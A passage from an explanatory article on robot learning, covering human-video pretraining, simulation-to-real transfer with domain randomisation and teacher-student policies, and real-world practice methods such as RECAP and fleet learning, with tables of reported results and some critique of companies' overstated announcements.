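Dyna's announcement overstates its results. It says success on "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but the newsletter topicqueue points out in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that this range comes from a single task. Dyna also says it trained on "video data alone", but its pretraining used hand tracking to label movements. The company designed, ran and scored the robot tests itself and hasn't released the model or the data. Outsiders could repeat some of the work on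 other models, because 27 of the 39 tasks used to measure robot error come from a public dataset.

Another of Dyna's experiments does support its emphasis on video. The company kept the video with movement labels at 50,000 hours and added as much as 50,000 hours without labels, from which the model learned only to predict images. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, but the error on human video did not improve. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced the error much less, from 0.10 to 0.084.

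This result is compatible with *Open-HumanWAM*, where image prediction alone was nearly useless, because the two experiments removed different things. Ma and colleagues took away the movement labels, while Dyna's starting point left out image prediction. Performance suffered in both cases, which suggests that a model needs to learn both how people move and what those movements do to the objects around them.

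The Chinese company JD also reported continuing gains, though over a much smaller range. According to topicqueue, its JoyAI-RA 0.5 model's scores on a real robot kept rising as human video increased from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. Unlike DYNA-2, the model also trained on more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

### Does the robot data have to come first?

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found that human video helped only if the model had already trained on varied robot data.

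The researchers recorded three to five hours of people doing each of four tasks, 14 hours in all. Each set of recordings showed something that the robot data lacked. The videos of people tidying a spice rack and the top of a dresser showed an unfamiliar home, and those of people clearing a table showed new objects such as kitchen tools. Robots had only packed eggs into cartons, so the egg videos showed people sorting them by colour. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, on equal parts human video and robot recordings of the most similar task.

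| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs (accuracy) | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) summarises this as about a twofold improvement. That is true of the spice rack and the dresser, but the other two tasks improved less. The egg task is still the most interesting, because the robot learned a rule from human video that no robot had demonstrated. Before it had seen eggs sorted, it put them in cartons more or less at random.

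The researchers then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less of the company's robot data. Models pretrained on none of it, or on only a quarter of its range of scenes and tasks, gained nothing from the human video. Those pretrained on three-quarters or more gained a lot, and adding data from other types of robot helped further. On the egg task, more robot pretraining eventually stopped helping the policy trained without human video, but it kept helping the one trained with it.

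Kareer and colleagues think varied robot data teaches the model to represent a task the same way regardless of which body performs it. When they mapped the model's internal activity in two dimensions, human and robot recordings formed separate groups after little pretraining and overlapped after a lot. The overlap fits their explanation, but the map can't show that it caused the improvement. The more varied sets of robot data were also larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

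Physical Intelligence's finding doesn't necessarily conflict with EgoScale, HumanScale and DYNA-2, because the experiments used human video differently. Kareer and colleagues used a few hours of it, late in training, to teach one thing that no robot had shown. The other three used thousands of hours at the start of training, and most of their robot tests then included robot demonstrations of the task. A model with no robot pretraining may be unable to learn a new sorting rule from five hours of human video but still benefit from 20,000 hours of it before learning from robot data.

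One of EgoScale's experiments is more like Physical Intelligence's. Zheng and colleagues gave their model a single robot demonstration of a new task and 100 recordings of people doing it. The robot scored 0.88 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing water bottles. For the bottle task, the model had one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. The robot failed when the researchers left out the middle stage of matching tasks. So the model needed some experience that connected human movements to the robot's, in addition to 20,000 hours of human video.

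This is consistent with Physical Intelligence's conclusion that human demonstrations are of little use to a model that can't relate them to a robot, but it suggests that learning to relate them takes less robot data. EgoScale's middle stage used only four hours of robot recordings, although they covered 344 tasks. The robot also failed without the human pretraining, so the matching tasks weren't enough by themselves either. Shirt folding wasn't entirely new to the robot, which had practised folding towels.

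*Open-HumanWAM* also tests robot data and human video together, using a larger model that is given a picture of the desired result. The model attempted the simulated tasks without any demonstrations of them. Increasing its robot data from about 2,000 to 14,600 hours raised success from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised it to 13.9%. On 20 tasks with real robots, adding the same video raised success from 20.0% to 30.5%. Human video clearly helped, but in simulation the extra robot data helped far more, with far fewer hours. This is roughly what we would expect from Physical Intelligence's account when a robot gets no demonstrations of the task.

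None of these experiments shows whether the variety in the pretraining data has to come from robots. To find out, researchers could pretrain the same model on several mixtures with equal hours and equally varied tasks, changing only the share that comes from robots. Every version would also need the same small set of matching human and robot recordings, because a model that has never controlled a robot can't be tested on one. They would then add a few hours of human video showing something new and test the robot on it without any robot demonstrations of it.

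Outside groups now have much of the human video they would need. Ma and colleagues have released their 50,000-hour dataset, and O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of a million-hour collection with hand and head tracking. If new human video helped only the versions with plenty of robot data, Physical Intelligence would be right about what makes the transfer possible. If the versions pretrained almost entirely on human data learned just as much from it, a few hours of robot recordings could be enough for a model to apply what it learned from people to a robot.

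## What can robots learn in simulation?

In a simulator, a robot can try a step, fall over and start again thousands of times without breaking anything. It can find out what happens when it moves differently, which it can't learn from video of people making movements that worked. Robots have learned to walk, dance and turn objects in their fingers this way. But a simulator only approximates real physics, so a policy that does well in it may do badly on a real robot. Researchers call this loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*.

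### Seven robot-years a day

A simulator calculates the forces on each part of a robot, advances the simulation by a few milliseconds, and repeats. Many simulators did this on a computer's main processor, while the policy trained on a *graphics processor* (GPU), a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once. Sending data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own work.

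Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this delay by keeping the physics, the policy and the training on one GPU. They simulated 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot called ANYmal, all controlled by the same policy. Each copy took 24 steps, or about half a second of walking. The training program then pooled the results, adjusted the policy and started the next round. After 1,500 rounds, the robots had taken

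4,096 × 24 × 1,500 ≈ 147 million steps.

At 50 steps a second, that is about 34 days of experience, although each copy had practised for only 12 minutes. The whole run took just under 20 minutes. A day has room for 72 such runs, which gives

72 × 34 days ≈ 2,450 days, or about 6.7 robot-years per day.

Simulators have since become faster. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer GPU. That is about 40 years of simulated robot experience per day if each step covers 20 milliseconds, or about ten years if each covers five.

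Adding more simulated robots eventually stops helping. Rudin and colleagues kept the total number of simulation steps per round fixed, so each robot walked for less time as they added more. The policy got much worse when each robot had less than about half a second per round, which is roughly the minimum needed to tell whether a step was good.

The simulated robots also needed to start on easy ground. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance moved back to an easier one. On the stairs, the step height increased from 5 to 20 centimetres as the difficulty rose. The real ANYmal then climbed stairs using the trained policy. Its laser scanner mapped the ground less accurately than the simulator did, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

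### Practising in many wrong worlds

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises the expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, N is the number of steps, and E averages over many attempts. For walking, Rudin and colleagues added up nine terms. One of the most important is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between the robot's speed and the commanded speed, in metres per second. This equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and about 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second. Other terms penalise jerky movements, wasted effort and collisions.

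A policy trained in a single simulated world may come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. *Domain randomisation* changes those details from one attempt to the next. If ξ stands for a list of settings such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, the objective becomes

J(π) = E_ξ[ E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N | ξ] ].

The inner average is the expected reward in one version of the world, and the outer one averages over all the versions.

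Suppose one gait scores 100 points on a floor with friction of exactly 0.8 but only 20 on any other floor, while a more cautious gait scores 80 everywhere. If the simulator always sets friction to 0.8, training will favour the first gait. If friction varies widely, the first gait will average little more than 20, and training will favour the second. The cautious gait is also the better choice for a real floor whose friction is unknown. Rudin and colleagues varied friction between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds.

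Randomising images can matter even more. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from simulated camera images. Without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° on real images.

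Domain randomisation covers only the differences that someone thought to vary, and a very wide range of simulated worlds can make the task too hard to learn. It also tends to produce cautious policies, unless the policy can infer which world it is in and adapt.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of such adaptation in a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, and the policy learned to turn them with five fingers without dropping the cube.

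The researchers began training with a single set of physical conditions. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a condition's range, the training program widened that range. Gravity, for example, eventually varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8). Training continued for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

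The researchers then tested the real hand ten times in each condition. Every trial used the same sequence of 43 moves, consisting of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube:

| Training and sensing | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically widened ranges, sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
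| Automatically widened ranges, cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% in the last column represents only two successful trials. The sequence was unusually long, since almost any scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. If every move had the same independent chance of success, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would require each move to succeed about 96% of the time.

The policy had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about four. When the researchers erased the memory partway through an attempt, the next flip took longer again. They also trained a separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an attempt but over 80% correct within ten seconds, although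 nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size.

A related experiment shows that a high score in simulation can be misleading. A robot hand had to turn a plain block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. Another policy, trained for the same time with automatically widened ranges, averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. With much longer training, the automatic approach averaged 32 on the real hand.

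### A teacher that knows everything

A simulator provides the exact position of every object and the force at every contact, information that a real robot lacks. Researchers can still use this information by training two policies. The *teacher* learns by reinforcement learning with access to everything in the simulator. The *student* receives only what the real robot's sensors would measure and learns to copy the teacher's actions.

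The student often needs a short history of sensor readings to make up for what it can't sense. If a finger joint keeps lagging behind its commands, for example, the object is probably heavy or stuck. Copying the teacher works less well when the history contains no such clue. If two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student can't match both actions.

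Liu, Wang and Yi (2025) used this method in *DexNDM* to train a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers. They trained five teachers, each on a different category of object, using simulator data that included the object's position and the forces on each finger. A single student then learned from the teachers' successful attempts. It received only the last ten joint positions and commands, the wrist's orientation and the axis to turn the object around, with no camera images or sense of touch. The researchers also tried a form of DAgger, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, but this failed either in simulation or on the real hand. They suggest that copying only successful attempts worked better because the task was so difficult.

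Teacher-student training can also help one policy control many bodies. Ai, Dai and colleagues generated about 1,000 robots with two, four or six legs and trained an expert policy for each (*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, 2025). Training the experts took more than 2 trillion simulated steps, or about five days on 160 GPUs. They then trained one student on recordings from 817 of these robots, giving it a description of each body.

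The student could control two real robots it had not trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. When the researchers restricted the movement of one of the Go2's knees by 20%, it walked with a steady limp. The objective has the same form as the one for domain randomisation, except that ξ is the robot's body.

### Walking and dancing

By late 2025, training a humanoid to walk took about as long as training ANYmal had in 2021. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single gaming GPU. Simulated humanoids had learned to run in under 20 minutes in *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but the new policies also worked on real robots. The training simulation had rough ground and varied friction,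 mass and motor delay. In the hardest version, it also pushed the robot every one to three seconds.

Seo and colleagues sped up training partly by keeping earlier steps and learning from them repeatedly, whereas the most common training method discards each batch of steps after updating the policy. They also used fewer than ten reward terms, when 20 or more had been common. Fast training is valuable because the first policy rarely works perfectly on a real robot, so engineers find out what the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again.

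Researchers can train a robot to dance by changing the reward. In *whole-body tracking*, the reward is higher the closer the robot's body stays to a recorded human motion, which software has adapted to the robot's joints. Seo and colleagues' G1 humanoid performed a dance of more than two minutes, and also lifting and pushing motions, including lifting a box. Al-Hafez and colleagues transferred a 43-second motion to another humanoid, the AgiBot X2 Ultra. The same reward can be used for acrobatics, since a cartwheel is only a harder motion to track. But these demonstrations don't show how often a robot would fall in repeated attempts, and a tracking policy can't determine when a cartwheel would be useful.

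Recordings of a robot's own movements can also help correct the simulator. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) used 200 recordings to train a network that predicts how a humanoid will respond to commands. Adapting the policy with this network reduced the error in the position of the robot's body parts by a third to a half in walking tests with extra weight, altered motor settings or low friction.

### Why handling objects is harder

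*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports successful transfer from simulation for hands and arms as well as legs. Handling objects still usually transfers less well than walking, and contact is a major reason. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and Rudin and colleagues saved computing time by simulating contacts only for the feet, lower legs, knees and main body. A hand turning an object makes and breaks contact with it many times a second, at points that keep shifting. A small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the object turns or slips out of the hand.

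Mistakes are also harder to recover from when handling objects than when walking. A robot that stumbles can often take another step, but a hand that drops an object has usually failed, and someone has to put the object back. The fingers also often hide the object from the camera, while a walking robot can measure most of what it needs with sensors in its own body.

Each new object also needs a model. For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues built one with 26 separate pieces, but a real cube is slightly elastic and its parts rub together in complicated ways. They did not try to match its physics exactly and relied on randomisation instead. Soft materials are even harder to model. A shirt has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to calculate how every part bends, stretches and rubs against the rest.

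Someone also has to write a reward for each task. A reward for walking at a given speed works on grass, gravel and stairs, but a reward for turning a lid doesn't help a robot learn to fold a towel. Even a slightly different object can require a change. Liu and colleagues had to add a reward for passing through an intermediate position before their simulated hand could turn long objects. *DexMani* (2026) reduces this work with guidance derived from human hand movements. In simulation, it helped four different robot hands learn more quickly how to unscrew a cap, without anyone specifying when each finger should let go.

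Despite these problems, some policies for handling objects have transferred well from simulation to real robots. For example, Xu and colleagues' jar-opening controller succeeded in 53 of 60 real attempts with lightly closed lids.

### Correcting the simulator with a box of balls

Turning an object in the air requires more precise control of the fingers. Liu and colleagues tried correcting the simulator with two methods that had worked for legged robots and robot arms, but the resulting policies couldn't rotate even a simple cylinder. Both methods used data only from an empty hand, which didn't show how an object's weight and resistance affect the fingers. Collecting data with objects in the hand was difficult because the hand kept dropping them.

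The researchers' solution was to put the hand in a container of soft balls and replay finger movements from the simulation. The balls pushed against the fingers in constantly changing ways, and the hand could run unattended because it had nothing to drop. From these recordings, a separate network for each joint learned to predict the joint's next position from its own recent positions and commands:

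qᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(recent positions and commands of joint i).

A final network learned to adjust the policy's commands. For example, a command might bend a joint to 30° in the simulator, while the learned model predicts that the real joint will reach only 28°. The adjustment network increases the command slightly so that the real joint reaches 30°.

The table shows how many full turns the real hand made before it dropped the object or stopped making progress, with its palm facing down and the object turning about a vertical axis. In the middle column, a single network predicted the movement of the whole hand:

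| Objects | No correction | Whole-hand model | One model per joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Small objects | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Irregular shapes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Using the whole-hand model made performance worse than leaving the policy unchanged. The model had learned from combinations of finger movements that occur when the hand is among the balls but not when it is turning an object. A single joint is under similar loads in both situations, so a model of one joint transfers better.

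With one model per joint, the hand also held regular objects for 38 seconds on average, up from 22, though many jobs would require a much longer hold. *DexFormer* (2026) trains one policy on many randomised hands, without modelling the real one. The policy uses its recent history to infer how the current hand behaves.

### Simulators learned from video

Instead of writing down the physics of every object, researchers can train a video model to predict what will happen. A world-action model predicts images and chooses actions, but a *learned simulator* receives an action from outside and predicts only its result:

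sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

In this formula, sₜ is the current image and aₜ is the action. The model samples the next image from the outcomes to which it assigns a high probability.

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on about 44,000 hours of egocentric human video. The video had no robot commands, so they used latent actions, the learned codes for what changes between two frames. They then replaced these codes with one robot's commands and trained the model further on recordings from that robot. A faster version produces about 11 frames a second and can continue for at least a minute.

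The amount of human video may matter less than it appears. In a shorter training experiment, Gao and colleagues measured how closely predicted images matched real ones in four tests with unfamiliar objects or actions. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement from human video came from the first 55 hours, which they recorded in their own laboratory. But this kind of pixel-by-pixel comparison can miss important errors, such as an object moving before the hand touches it. In 73.5% of comparisons, volunteers preferred the physics in the larger final model's videos to the physics in videos from a model trained without the human video.

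Researchers can use DreamDojo to test policies without a robot. Gao and colleagues ran several versions of a fruit-packing policy in 20 real scenes and in simulated copies of them. The real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.995, so the simulator was very good at ranking the versions, but it often overestimated their success rates. A high correlation doesn't rule that out. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a simulator predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high.

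A robot can also use the simulator to plan. Five versions of the fruit-packing policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the result of each, and another network chose the most promising action. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random. In a third use, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a simulated humanoid in real time.

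DreamDojo does worse with unusual actions, such as slapping or waving quickly, and it reproduces subtle failures poorly. Missing those failures would be a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because a policy could earn rewards for a weak grip that works only in the predicted video. DreamDojo also shows only one camera view, while many robot policies need several.

In *Wh0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a video model to produce training examples rather than to simulate the results of a robot's actions. They photograph the robot's workspace, add objects to the picture with an image editor, and have the model generate a video of a human hand picking up or moving them. Hand-tracking software then estimates the hand's movements, which become action labels. Generating 50,000 videos took about 270 GPU-hours.

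The researchers added these videos to 400 teleoperated demonstrations and tested a humanoid on 18 tasks not in the demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 8.3% to 38.9%. Adding real videos of people from an existing dataset instead raised it to only 21.4%, but those videos showed other places. Generated videos that didn't match the robot's workspace did about as well, at 20.0%, so the main advantage of generated video seems to be that researchers can choose the setting.

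The generated videos were also of little use by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model that hadn't been pretrained on real human video succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, even when trained on all 50,000 generated videos. The video model also doesn't calculate forces, so it can show a hand lifting a cup with a grip that would slip in reality. The tracking software would still turn that movement into a training example.

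## How do robots improve by practising in the real world?

A robot that practises with real objects has no sim-to-real gap, because it learns with the same friction, cloth and worn joints it will work with later. Practice can also improve a robot in ways that demonstrations usually can't. It can make the robot faster than the people it copied, teach it to recover from its own mistakes, and turn a policy that usually works into one that almost always does. But real practice is slow and takes a lot of human work.

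### Why demonstrations aren't enough

According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. In a workplace, if a robot folds boxes with 90% success, someone has to deal with ten bad boxes in every hundred, compared with one at 99%.

Much of the problem is small errors that compound, and DAgger-style corrections help with these. But the person supervising has to notice a mistake at the right moment and take over smoothly, which works better when the robot drops a cup than when it hesitates slightly. In the paper on the same model, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report that once their laundry policy was nearly as fast as an expert, the expert found it hard to correct. Training the policy to copy the robot's own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes,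 so training needs a way to identify which actions helped.

### What practice costs

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day of practice in which 96 two-armed robots packed phones into boxes from 10:37 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. Their 9,834 attempts took about 660 robot-hours, which is less experience than Rudin and colleagues' simulator produced in 20 minutes.

People had to mark each attempt as a success or failure, put everything back in place and watch for danger. When the operators went to lunch, all 96 robots stopped for an hour. Even during working hours, only 65 robots on average were carrying out the task at any moment. Something broke down about every 22 minutes, usually a computer or the network and sometimes a joint, battery or sensor. But the training system restarted only the affected robots, so faults took up just 1.3% of the total time, far less than the pauses between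 attempts when operators reset the scene.

Practice wears out hardware, and a robot that tries new movements can hurt someone or break things. Researchers limit this risk by starting with a policy that already works fairly well and keeping a person nearby.

### How RECAP works

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6, a version of the company's π0.6 model, with a method called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of one task. After that, the robot practised in rounds.

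In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake. Every attempt receives a reward at each step t:

- −1 for each step before the end,
- 0 at the end if the attempt succeeded,
- −C at the end if it failed, where C is a large number.

The researchers then train a second network, the *value function*, to look at the camera images and predict the total reward still to come:

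V(oₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T].

If success is certain, V is simply minus the number of steps left. If failure looks likely, V is much lower. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of outcomes and averages them. (It also rescales the numbers to lie between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

The next stage works out the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better things went than the value function expected:

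A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Amin and colleagues set n to 50 steps, or one second. Suppose a robot making espresso is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, and the value function predicts 5,000 more steps. If the robot grasps it well, the prediction a second later might be 4,900 steps. The advantage is

−50 − 4,900 + 5,000 = +50,

because one second of work brought the robot two seconds closer to the end. If it grasps the handle at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 5,300 steps, and the advantage is

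−50 − 5,300 + 5,000 = −350.

A crooked grasp on the portafilter may cause no problem until the robot tries to fit it into the machine half a minute later. But the value function has learned from other attempts that crooked grasps lead to problems, so it gives the low score to the grasp itself.

RECAP turns each advantage, A, into a label, I, which is positive if A is above a threshold ε and negative otherwise. The researchers usually chose ε so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised ε until only about 10% did. Expert corrections always count as positive.

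Finally, the policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. The training objective is to minimise

E[−log π(a | o) − α log π(a | I, o)].

The first term trains the policy to predict what the robot and its demonstrators did in a situation, and the second trains it to predict what they did given whether the action turned out well or badly. The constant α balances the two. The policy receives the outcome as a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In practice, the researchers get the same effect as α by leaving out this label in 30% of the examples. They use flow matching for the movements because the exact probability of an action is hard to calculate. When the robot is deployed, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

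### Why asking for better actions works

Suppose that in earlier attempts the robot grasped the portafilter straight half the time and crooked half the time. After scoring, 80% of the straight grasps have positive labels, but only 20% of the crooked ones do. Among all the positive examples, the share of straight grasps is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A policy that has learned this pattern and receives the positive label will therefore grasp straight 80% of the time, up from 50%. It is still imitating its own past actions, but it now favours the better ones. Another setting can exaggerate the difference between positive and typical actions. In this example, doubling its strength would raise the share of straight grasps to 94%, though Amin and colleagues warn that high settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

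In this example, the calculation can't favour grasping the handle from the left if no person or robot has ever done so. RECAP therefore depends on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to introduce new behaviours.

After each round, the researchers retrain both networks from their original pretrained versions on all the data collected so far, which stops errors from building up between rounds. Amin and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version that a round takes an average of about 200 hours on one H100. The value function isn't needed after training, so the finished robot runs as fast as before.

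### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success within a time limit and *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. They compared the final policies with versions trained on demonstrations of the same task but without practice:

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
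| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Folding, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | 600 per round, plus 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput doubled in the second round |

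Most of the increase in throughput must have come from faster attempts. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10% and attempts took as long as before, throughput would rise by only an eighth. Practice doesn't always help immediately. In the box task, throughput dropped after the first round before it doubled.

According to the announcement, the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. This is inconsistent with the paper's finding that failures halved, because if the success rate had more than doubled to over 90%, failures would have fallen by at least 80%.

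In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper concludes that practice alone can remove a specific mistake, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections in this experiment, as well as about 1,000 without.

Amin and colleagues also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, although the announcement shows drinks being made from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which is 18 hours. Another folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and a third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the robots can keep going, which short tests don't. But the success rates in the table come from the settings where the robots practised, so they don't show how well the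 policies would do elsewhere.

The training method seems to matter as well as the data. In tests on T-shirts and shorts, two established reinforcement-learning methods used the same recordings and barely improved on the policy that had never practised. One, which mostly ignores bad actions, produced a fairly reliable but much slower robot. Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's unassisted attempts, also gave worse results than RECAP.

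### Practising the last millimetre

RECAP adjusts a model with billions of parameters, which is a lot to train if the robot has trouble with only a few seconds of a task. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which may be easy to pick up but is much harder to line up quickly with a tiny screw. A robot could practise that step for an afternoon if the training were fast enough.

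The company's solution, which Xu, Springenberg and colleagues describe in *RL Token*, is to leave the large model unchanged and train two small networks beside it. An extra network compresses the values the large model has computed from the camera images into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A decoder must be able to reconstruct those values from the token, so the token has to keep most of the useful information. The two small networks take the token and the robot's joint positions as input.

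One of them, the *critic*, estimates how likely a short chunk of actions is to lead to success, with a discount for taking longer. The other, the *actor*, receives the chunk ã that the large model proposes and changes it into a new chunk a. Its training minimises

E[−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²],

where x is the token and joint positions, Q is the critic's estimate, and β controls how strongly the training penalises departures from the proposal. Suppose that each millimetre further left adds 0.1 to Q and that β is 0.1. Moving d millimetres then gives −0.1d + 0.1d², which is smallest at d = 0.5, so the actor learns to shift the movement left by half a millimetre. Keeping close to the proposal means the robot doesn't have to discover the task from scratch. In some training examples the researchers hide the proposal from the actor, because otherwise it might just copy it.

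With this method, a robot practised driving screws, fastening zip ties, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Within minutes to a few hours, it became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of a task. On a difficult screw insertion, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%. In some cases it also worked faster than an expert teleoperator. A person still labelled each attempt and sometimes took over, and a 35% failure rate on that screw insertion is too high for factory use.

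NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model had better final results on similar work, with success rates of 88% to 96% on three insertion tasks after practising on real robots.

### Pooling the experience of many robots

A robot practising alone learns from only one table, one set of objects and its own slightly loose joints, so the resulting policy may work poorly on other robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one robot practised assembling a stool while a person corrected it, and the policy's success rate on two other robots of the same model fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. When eight robots practised, the rate rose to 80%.

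In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 AgiBot robots practised eight tasks at once and shared one policy. Four robots restocked groceries, and three worked on each of the longer jobs, which took three to five minutes: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. The policy first trained on old recordings, including failures. The robots then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in all, while a central computer kept training the policy on their attempts and sending them updated versions. RECAP, by contrast, retrains only after a batch of practice is finished.

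The central computer also trains a critic. For each situation, a separate network predicts the range of values that the critic gives to recorded actions. A chosen point in that range is used to set the critic's training target for the previous step. The average could hide a rare action that worked well, so Wang and colleagues aim for a more optimistic point when the network is confident and a more cautious one when it isn't. In practice, the chosen point during the first stage was on average the 52nd percentile, hardly above the median. The critic then indicates how to change an action to improve it, and the training turns this into a correction for each step of flow matching.

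| Training method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| RECAP, rebuilt by Wang and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Corrections from people | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Learning while Deploying, old recordings only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, with four hours of practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

More than half of the gain over demonstrations came from better use of old recordings. Four hours of practice added the rest and helped most on the long tasks. It also helped the robots finish those tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with demonstrations only. The paper calls the final figure a 95% success rate, but scoring on the long tasks gives credit for each completed step, and half credit for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the teas reached the table.

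People also stepped in to help during the practice, whereas *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no corrections at this stage. Its robots start from a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, and then learn only from their own successes. When an attempt fails, the system takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did there. For example, if one robot fumbles a charger, it can learn from another that held its charger the same way and recovered.

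The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that hadn't taken part in the practice. Average success on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Six human teleoperators doing the same tasks under the same rules averaged almost 17 points less than the robots, so practice can clearly take a policy past the people who control the robot by hand. (The rules were strict. In phone packing, for example, a pause of more than eight seconds counted as failure.)

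The same study tried simplified versions of RECAP and of the method in *RL Token*. RECAP averaged about 86% success and the *RL Token* method about 85%, both better than the starting policy, but RECAP made phone packing slightly worse. This isn't a fair test of the original RECAP, because the simplified version used one round of practice, a smaller value function and a policy that had never trained with advantage labels. The results suggest that RECAP's performance depends on more than its basic idea.

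### Does deployment feed itself?

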